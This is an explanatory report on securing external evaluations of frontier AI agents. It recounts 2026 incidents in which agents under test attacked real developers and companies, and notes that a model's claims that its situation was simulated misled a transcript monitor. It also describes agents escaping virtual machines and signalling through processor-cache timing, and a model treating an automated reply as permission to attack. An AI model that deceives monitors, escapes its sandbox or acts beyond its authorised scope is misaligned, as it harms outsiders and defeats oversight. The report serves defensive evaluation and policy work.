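The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing malicious software. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It dropped the plan only when the text stated outright that the system was on the public internet, and even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the software.

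Tools for reading the model's internal activity gave weak signs that it had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

The research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. But when the researchers replayed up to ten actions from that moment, the model backed off in only 5.5% of cases. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

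Comparing several models on the same task is another way to separate the model's effect from that of the set-up. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. AISI's figures also show Mythos 5 behaving worse than the other models, though AISI hasn't said how evenly the faulty instructions were spread across the models.

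These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that tried to provoke the models. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had also written that at least part of the situation was fake, and in these exercises it was right. Acting badly in simulations is still a problem if a model can't reliably recognise them.

Training may explain some of the difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference. The company now considers this a mistake that probably made the model less safe, though it has found no single root cause.

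Anthropic also imitated parts of the Hugging Face attack in a simplified simulation. None of its production models attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately encouraged to game its scoring during training attacked it in 38% of runs. This makes flawed training a plausible cause of what OpenAI's agents did, but it can't establish what happened in OpenAI's training. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

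Anthropic and OpenAI are judging their own models here and have an interest in the result. Anthropic's September account is therefore more credible than its July one, because in September Anthropic put more of the blame on its own product.

It is unclear what the agent in AISI's most serious case understood. At one point in its reasoning, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, but it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. AISI says its analysis presents a mixed picture.

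### Missing supervision

A lack of supervision explains why the agents could continue for so long, though not why they attacked anyone. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran and caught the problem through its general security checks. Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident for about seven months before it found the attack.

Recording everything isn't enough if the reviewer is easily misled. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor that reads transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions, the monitor flagged about half of them.

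Both developers had working protections that they didn't use in these tests. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards in its products would have identified the attack as unsafe. Evaluators who switch off such filters need another way to stop the agent.

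Willison found AISI's incident entirely unsurprising, given that the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. AISI partly agrees, saying it had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### What the institutions changed

AISI's cyber ranges used to have internet access by default, but AISI now requires staff to justify access for each evaluation. It is also adding network controls and live monitoring to the ranges, checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour.

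Anthropic first responded by halting cyber evaluations on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt to training. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. It has also added monitors that halt a run if the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Its pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, a situation it had never tested before.

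OpenAI plans to tighten network and access controls across its research systems, run automated security tests regularly, and monitor its models' chains of thought. It also plans to change how it trains models and set up a central process for responding to incidents.

METR is to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. Their agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its case, but the two were still working out the scope. METR doesn't appear to have published a review of that case, so the only public explanation of why AISI's test went wrong is AISI's own.

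## Guarding the test: limits on the agent and security of the evaluator

Giving an outside evaluator access to a model carries two risks. The agent may harm people outside the test, as happened in the summer of 2026, or a person may steal or misuse the evaluator's access. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for GPT-6 Astra, whose safeguards have to cover both malicious use by people and unauthorised action by the model. Each risk needs its own precautions. A hardware security key can keep a thief out of the evaluator's account but doesn't restrain an agent the evaluator has started, and cutting the agent off from the internet doesn't stop a tester from selling the transcripts.

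### A checklist for agent tests

In November 2026, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for tests in which agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which the tester has reduced the model's safeguards. It recommends working out beforehand how an agent could misuse each of these. The checklist below combines this kind of ordinary safety practice with what evaluators learned from the incidents.

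1. Write down the scope. List the systems the agent may touch, put everything else off limits, including real people, and tell the agent what to do if its target is missing. AISI and Anthropic hadn't set such limits, and a plain prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But the Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or built-in safeguards. The cost in realism is that a criminal wouldn't give the model these rules, and they may hide a tendency to overstep. An evaluator who wants to measure that tendency can leave the rules out in a simulation.

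2. Keep the network closed unless the test can't work without a connection. An agent can't attack a company it can't reach, even if its instructions are wrong. But it also can't download tools or look things up, as a human attacker would. Copying the tools and documentation into the sandbox beforehand removes much of this cost. If the test needs one outside address, allow only that one.

3. Give the agent no real credentials. Its passwords and keys should open only test accounts and expire soon after the run. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack that CAISI developed against ChatGPT Agent. It could take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, but would gain little from an agent that had only dummy accounts. The cost is that new accounts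 have no old emails or contacts, which a model may notice.

4. Watch the run live. AISI's worst episode lasted about 34 hours, and nobody can undo an attack by reading the log afterwards. Software can do most of the watching if it can alert a person at any hour. It should also judge the agent's commands separately from its explanations, because Mythos 5's explanations misled Anthropic's monitor. The agent needn't see any of this, so realism hardly suffers. Having a person approve every command would cost much more, since the evaluator would no longer be testing an agent that works alone.

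5. Decide in advance what stops the run. Reasons might include contact with an unlisted address or a message to a real person. Without a rule, an evaluator watching a promising run may be tempted to let it continue. Whoever is on duty should be able to stop the run without asking permission, and the Australian guidance recommends testing the emergency shutdown. The cost is that false alarms will end some runs that would have stayed within bounds.

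6. Check the configuration before each batch of runs. Try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Confirm that the target works, that the agent has the right instructions, and that the fictional company doesn't share its name with a real one. A shared or similar name contributed to incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI. These checks take time but cost no realism.

7. Tell anyone affected as soon as possible. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they couldn't have protected themselves. The evaluator needs logs that show every outside system the agent contacted, or she won't know whom to tell. This step may be embarrassing, but it doesn't make the test less realistic.

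The sandbox shouldn't contain revealing information about the evaluator either. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures. It also inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Adding these protections after an incident takes time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had made the changes it promised after the July incident. AISI was ready to resume most evaluation work around 1 October, about two months after the incident.

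### The limits of a closed network

OpenAI has found it hard to close a network off from the internet completely. After the Hugging Face attack, it reduced the ways its agents could reach the internet but kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 20 September, a model in training got online through a misconfigured DNS server, part of the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models until 1 October.

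OpenAI also had its own agents search for ways out. They found vulnerabilities in almost all of the remaining services, which gave them limited internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some escaped from their virtual machines, the software that separates an agent from the physical computer. Others communicated by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI has since fixed vulnerabilities and added monitoring for such messages.

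OpenAI still considers complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The company says its monitoring currently catches every escape attempt, but accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. The strictest option is an air gap, a physical separation from the internet. According to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thinks this would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world. He doubts that the extra security would justify the cost.

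An outside evaluator has a much smaller system to isolate. But she usually can't use an air gap either, because her software has to reach the model through the developer's API. Even if the sandbox is sealed, the machine that sends commands into it is online, so she still needs live supervision and a stop rule.

A closed network also limits the harm from mistakes. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that it ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off. The misconfigured router in that range therefore didn't expose any real company, while the open connection in Irregular's environment exposed several.

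### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI has since shown that it can study attacks like those of July without putting outsiders at risk. On 28 September 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack corrupts software that other people will install. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the model's cyber classifiers switched off, and everything the agent could attack was simulated.

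Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. These actions closely resembled what Claude Mythos 5 had done to real people in July.

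The difference between Astra and Sol is probably not due to chance. If AISI ran each model the same number of times, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With 48 independent runs per model, the 95% intervals would be about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol, and two equally attack-prone models would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. More runs with the same percentages would be stronger evidence of a difference.

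AISI then repeated the test with instructions that limited the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor would presumably have refused, so the 29.2% partly reflects how AISI designed the reply. But agents often run with nobody to answer them, and it is worrying that a model would treat a vague automatic message as permission to attack someone. In a live test, evaluators should set the automated reply to refuse any such request.

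OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites OpenAI's figures that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering independent findings, although the system card, a longer document about the model's safety, included them.

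Both sets of results could be right if Astra improved in the situations OpenAI tested and became worse in the one AISI tested. A developer that relied on its own figure of 0% would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to let an outsider design some of the tests.

### Can simulation replace live access?

Simulation can replace most live testing for finding out whether a model would attack outsiders. No one had to receive a malicious email for AISI to get a result from Astra that was bad enough to act on. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. As in other simulated tests, the result could overstate or understate how likely the model is to attack. AISI therefore concludes only that Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

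Live access doesn't reliably solve this problem, though. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI can't yet tell whether the agents in July understood that their actions were real. An evaluator can therefore put outsiders at risk without learning how the model behaves when it knows its actions are real.

A better argument for live access is that a simulation based on past incidents mainly tests for failures that people already know about. AISI considers past incidents valuable for assessing models, but it calls the search for new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question. The live test in July did reveal a new kind of failure, but it did so by accident and harmed strangers, so it is not a good model for future tests.

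Simulations can also take months to build and still leave out features of real networks. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Astra solved it, so AISI's five months of work became outdated much sooner than it expected. The range was also small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old software, so it was very unlike most companies' networks, according to Help Net Security. A live test on a consenting company's network would include these features, but a mistake could disrupt the company's business.

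For tasks that need the web, OpenAI has built an "offline world" of stored web pages, and says live access isn't necessary for most evaluation. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has also disabled live web access in its internal evaluations. Stored pages work well for reading tasks, but are less useful when a website has to respond to the agent, because the evaluator must simulate the response. Simulating people is harder than simulating web pages.

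Testing whether an agent can trace a private person requires the live web, but the evaluator can use volunteers as targets and block the agent from posting or sending messages.

### The Access-Risk Matrix

The Access-Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, gives the fullest treatment of the second danger, theft or misuse of the access. It is meant to help a developer decide what to protect when an evaluator asks for a particular kind of access.

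The matrix covers seven security risks. Model theft means copying the model, either by taking its weights or by training another model on its answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. Model manipulation means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor. The jailbreak category also includes prompt injection. The other three are accidental exposure of sensitive information, theft of credentials, and access that persists after the authorised period. An eighth column, weaponisation, covers real-world harm that these risks may lead to.

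Hurel and colleagues rate each combination of access and risk as high (H), medium (M) or low (L), or mark it as not applicable (–):

| Access type | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | M | L | – | H | M | L | M | M |
| Reading model internals | H | M | – | M | M | H | M | – |
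| Changing model internals | M | – | H | H | H | M | M | H |
| Configuration | – | – | L | M | – | M | M | M |
| Training data | – | H | M | L | M | H | M | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | M | L | M | L | H | M | – |
| Tools and scaffolding | – | – | – | M | – | – | – | H |
| Computing infrastructure | M | L | M | L | M | M | H | H |

The ratings describe how much the access contributes to a risk, not how bad the result would be. A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, which would be significantly harder to carry out without it. Medium means the access meaningfully helps, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

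Even ordinary queries carry some risk in this scheme, because someone could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model's internals the most dangerous kind of access.

Tools and scaffolding, the access that matters most in agentic testing, have only two ratings. Prompt injection through outside content that the tools process is rated medium, and backdoors in the tools, which could let an attacker keep access, are rated high. The other six boxes are marked not applicable. This is odd for credentials, because an earlier table in the same paper lists their theft among the risks of this kind of access.

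The paper's scope helps explain the ratings. Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation by people, unintentional failures, and misbehaviour by the model, but they focus on the first two, and only on human agency.

The incidents show that this scope is too narrow for agentic testing. In AISI's test, the agents used internet access that AISI had given them, so nobody had to steal a password or break into the evaluator's systems. An evaluator could follow every control in the paper and still let this happen. The matrix needs another column for harm that the agent does to outsiders. By the paper's definition, live tools would rate high in that column, because without them the agent could not have attacked anyone.

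The omission is understandable, since the paper appeared two months before the July incidents became public. Hurel and colleagues also warned that agentic systems would bring risks their categories didn't fully capture, and described the matrix as a living document. Their distinction between human failures and model misbehaviour remains useful as long as evaluators consider both together. In Irregular's environment, people left the connection open and the models misused it. The two dangers can also overlap, because an agent that collects passwords, as an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did, threatens security just as a human thief does.

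### Credentials, vetting and other controls

Hurel and colleagues pair the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. Developers are responsible for all the technical controls, and responsibility for most of the others is shared. The table of controls has no row for model manipulation, although in the matrix they rate that risk as high for anyone who can change a model's internals. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which they list as a control for jailbreaks, covers part of this risk.

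Credentials deserve the most attention because stealing them can make many other attacks possible. An evaluator's key to a model without safeguards would be valuable to a criminal. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen the access tokens of Drift, Salesloft's customer-service chatbot, and used them to take large volumes of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. To prevent similar thefts, Hurel and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication, hardware security keys, and permissions limited to what each person needs. Access should expire automatically, and someone should check for forgotten accounts when the evaluation ends.

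Once someone copies a model's weights, the developer can't revoke access the way it can by canceling a stolen key. When Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The recommended controls for weights therefore include secure computing environments from which no one can export them.

The paper proposes a mandatory security review of the evaluating organisation before it gets access, background checks on its staff, and different levels of access depending on clearance and the purpose of the test. Contracts should require evaluators to report breaches, destroy data when they finish, and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours.

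These requirements are reasonable for someone who handles weights or a helpful-only model. Applied to everyone, they might exclude small research groups that only need to send questions to a model, and leave the developer with fewer independent critics. Hurel and colleagues' first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. A sensible compromise is to vet people according to what they could steal or misuse, so a university team with limited query access faces fewer checks than a contractor with the weights.

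Good security doesn't guarantee evaluators access, however. In 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI had said in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. A British minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but this access depends on voluntary agreements.

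### Who answers for what an agent does

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so anyone it harms must seek compensation from the people or organisations involved in the test, such as the evaluator who ran it, the developer who supplied the model, or a contractor who built the environment. Under ordinary negligence law, a court would usually ask whether each of them owed the victim a duty of care and took reasonable precautions.

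AISI made the most important choices in its own test. Its technical report, which Willison quotes, describes internet access as a deliberate part of the configuration. Responsibility is harder to divide in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic and Irregular had set up the test together.

Criminal liability is less likely. Unauthorised access offences generally require intent, and an evaluator who believed the network was closed would not have it. But recklessness is enough for some computer offences, including in Britain. No court appears to have applied these principles to an agent under test yet.

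The standard of reasonable care may become stricter as official guidance accumulates. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, though it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers. Courts can treat even voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done. After the incidents of 2026, an evaluator who gives an agent unsupervised internet access can hardly claim the danger was unforeseeable.

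A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Hurel and colleagues include liability waivers and safe harbours for good-faith research among their contractual controls. They also cite *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 position paper in which Longpre and colleagues ask developers to commit not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Researchers may need this protection because a safety test often involves asking a model for what the developer's terms of service forbid.

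A developer's promise not to sue an evaluator doesn't bind third parties. If the evaluator's agent shuts down a bakery's ordering system and costs it £3,000, the bakery can still claim its loss. Online platforms can also still enforce their terms of service, which an AI developer can't waive for them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed the agent's actions in AISI's test violated its terms.

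A developer could go further and agree to pay the evaluator's costs if a third party sues. This indemnity would change who pays, but the bakery would still have its claim. A new law could remove that claim, but then people who never agreed to take part in a test would bear the losses it caused, and evaluators would have less reason to keep their networks closed.

It would be better if the testing agreement named who is responsible for each checklist item, who notifies victims and who compensates them, and required insurance for the rest. A text-only evaluator needs fewer of these protections because the developer is most likely to be the one who objects to her test. As an agent gains access to more outside systems, more people could have claims that the developer can't waive.

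## Choosing the model version, the depth of access and the time allowed

Before a test starts, the evaluator and the developer must agree which version of the model the evaluator gets, how much of its inner workings she can see, and how long she can use it. More generous terms make her results more accurate, but most also create a risk.

### The final model or an earlier checkpoint

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who tests an earlier checkpoint may describe a model that nobody will use. SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risks, assesses snapshots as close as possible to the version customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards.

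An evaluator who waits for the final version may have only a few days to test it before launch. A good compromise is to build and debug the test on an earlier checkpoint, then repeat the most important runs on the final one. An early checkpoint may have had little safety training, so she should guard it as she would a model with its safeguards removed. She should also ask the developer to keep the tested version available after newer ones replace it, so that someone else can repeat the test.

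### Refusals and classifiers

Using a helpful-only model or switching off the classifiers keeps evaluators from mistaking a blocked answer for a lack of ability. Such tests show what the model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards, but not how hard it is to get past them.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests, and a classifier tested separately catches 90% of the same requests. If their failures are independent, 1% of the requests get through, but if the classifier misses exactly the requests the model fails to refuse, 10% do. The evaluator needs to test the model alone, the classifier alone and both together to find out how much their failures overlap.

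An evaluator can find gaps in a classifier faster if she sees its scores as well as its decisions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock and colleagues, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with scores, known vulnerabilities and details of how the safeguards work. The risk is that notes from such a test would show anyone who obtained them how to get past the product's safeguards.

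For propensity tests, the main runs should use the version the developer will release, because its safety training is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. A helpful-only version is a useful comparison. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that it could reveal tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

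### Why removing safeguards is riskier for agents

With text-only access, a person would still have to act on anything a helpful-only model wrote. The new dangers are a leak and a dishonest tester, and the developer can reduce both by vetting testers and restricting storage.

When an agent can reach outside systems, the safeguards also protect people outside the test from the model. Removing those safeguards can lead to harm even if everyone involved is honest, as the incidents of 2026 showed. The models in Anthropic's tests still had their safety training. A helpful-only agent would also lack some of that training, so it might behave worse.

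It therefore makes sense to limit what the agent can reach whenever the evaluator removes a safeguard. To learn both what an agent can do without safeguards and how it behaves on the live internet, she can run one test without safeguards in a sealed sandbox and another with live access and the classifiers on. Neither test directly shows what an agent without safeguards would do online. She would need a simulation for that.

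### The reasoning text

Access to the raw chain of thought helps an evaluator tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real limit on ability. Charnock and colleagues class this as black-box access because the model writes the reasoning.

The main risk of sharing a model's reasoning text is that a competitor could use it to train an imitation. It may be more useful for this than the answers alone. The reasoning text can also contain hazardous details that the final answer leaves out, so it needs the same storage as the rest of the transcript.

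### Fine-tuning and probabilities

Fine-tuning reduces the risk of underestimating a model, because further training may bring out an ability that prompts don't. It is especially relevant if customers will be able to fine-tune the model. But it can also remove the model's refusals, and the training data might help someone else do the same to another copy.

Grey-box access can also include the probabilities of possible next tokens, which can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. Suppose a model would begin a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the answers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If she can read the probabilities, she can see the 0.01% on her first query.

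Using token probabilities to measure how often a model gives dangerous answers works best when the danger is apparent from the first few words. If the model reasons before answering, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it wrote, so an evaluator still has to sample many versions of that reasoning. She also can't use the probability of any single token to predict whether a 30-hour agent run will succeed.

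The probabilities can reveal how a developer built the model, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024. At its last step, a typical language model calculates

z = Wh,

where h is a list of d numbers describing its internal state, W is a fixed table of weights, and z is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 8,000. Each list of scores then has 100,000 entries, but no more than 8,000 such lists can be independent of each other. Someone who collects slightly more than 8,000 full lists can therefore work out d, the width of the model, which the developer may want to keep secret. Returning only the few highest scores makes this harder.

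### The model's internals

Some flaws are almost impossible to find just by prompting a model and reading its outputs. For example, a backdoor triggered by four particular words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could have any of 10¹⁶ trigger phrases. An evaluator who can see the model's activations or calculate gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output) can look for signs of the backdoor without guessing the phrase, but may still miss it.

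Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case for such access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Their conclusion is now common in the field. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats it but finds little consensus on appropriate protocols and no clear way to balance useful access against the risk of theft and misuse. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers still decide who gets access and in what form.

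Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from open-weight models, because outsiders can examine those without permission. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model. (Casper is one of them, so their support for his earlier conclusion isn't independent.)

Internals are also the riskiest thing to share. Activations and gradients may help someone reconstruct parts of a model or, in some cases, its weights. Hurel and colleagues rate reading internals as a high theft risk in their Access-Risk Matrix.

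### Days of access

A short deadline mostly leads to false reassurance. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but Charnock and colleagues think evaluators will usually lack time to build new tests, adapt the scaffold or repeat failed runs.

Short access periods limit agentic tests most, because each run can take days. Even if an evaluator starts many runs at once, seven days allow only three rounds as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy (42.6 hours). If the first round reveals a faulty tool and the second a token limit that is too low, only one round remains. Twenty business days would allow about 14 rounds if testing continued through the weekends.

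Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. It also gives a thief longer to use a stolen account. The developer may change the model in the meantime, which is another reason to repeat the main tests on the final version.

### AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine these choices into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below:

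| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Pre-release API, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning text, classifiers on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients and raw token scores, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, direct access to classifiers |
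| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, the model's specification, its system prompt and tools, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Details of tool and data connections, settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of internal tests | Make-up of the training data, design of the scaffold, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, staff access rules |
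| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step-changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

(A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message.)

The levels are useful for negotiation because "access to the model" can mean many different things. They also show that an evaluator can have good access to the model and still lack information she needs. For example, if she doesn't know that the system prompt forbids a topic, she may think the model knows nothing about it when it is actually following instructions.

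Charnock and colleagues are less convincing on time. They describe AL1 as leaving too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, but AL2 has the same minimum time. They also say that a company can mix levels, for instance by giving grey-box access for a shorter time. Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline, since token probabilities give more precise results from fewer queries, but extra documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them.

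The levels also don't rank reach. Tools and permissions are listed under information that the developer gives the evaluator about the finished product. At AL1, an evaluator might learn that the product can browse the web and send email, but the level doesn't determine whether the agent she tests may do either. The testing agreement should specify reach separately, for example "AL2, sealed sandbox, no outside hosts".

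### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, covers the same choices in less detail. It commits signatories to giving evaluation teams "adequate access", including "as appropriate" activations, gradients, raw token scores, reasoning text and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The same commitment on access, information and time applies to independent external evaluators.

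The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative approaches. This may overrate AL1, because the Code elsewhere calls for "at least" state-of-the-art methods of bringing out a model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

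On time, the Code gives as an example that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". This is weaker than the requirement Charnock and colleagues describe, because a signatory could argue that a particular test needed less time, though one week for a new agentic test would be harder to defend.

Although the access levels don't rank tools, the Code requires elicitation to match how people are likely to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. This requires a realistic agent, but not necessarily live access.

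After releasing a model, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

A signatory is exempt from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account.

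Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an external test without the evaluator's express permission. This rule protects her independence and her questions, but in an agent test it could also prevent the developer from noticing that an agent without safeguards has started attacking someone. The evaluator should either permit monitoring for that purpose alone or make sure that her own monitoring is good enough to detect such an attack.

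Following the Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may choose other appropriate methods. The relevant rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to a model or recalling it, began a year later. An evaluator who gets only ten days therefore can't use the Code to demand ten more, but the developer may have to explain to the Commission why ten were enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may also influence expectations outside Europe.

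### AEF-1

Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

AEF-1 calls for enough technical access to assess what the evaluation covers. It recommends sharing the system prompt, internal test results, known vulnerabilities and information about training where relevant, and allowing fine-tuning if users will be able to fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues complain that neither AEF-1 nor the EU Code specifies when each kind of access is necessary.

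SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes how it meets the other conditions. It keeps control of its methods and analysis, never accepts funding that depends on the results, and discloses which versions it tested and for how long. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

This disclosure may be the most useful part of AEF-1, because it can stop an evaluator from presenting a limited test as a thorough one, even though the standard can't force a developer to share anything.

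### What evaluators received in 2026

The best-known examples of short access date from 2025, when external evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. As of January 2026, no company appeared to have given anyone more than the 20 business days mentioned in the Code.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR lists API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards) and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied the guide to its coding agent and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is better than ordinary customers get, but all the model access is at AL1. METR lists no access to fine-tuning, token probabilities or internals.

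Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models. Sol fits neither category, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's new flagship and treats it as having High capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies, because existing contracts and technical controls can handle most of the added risk.

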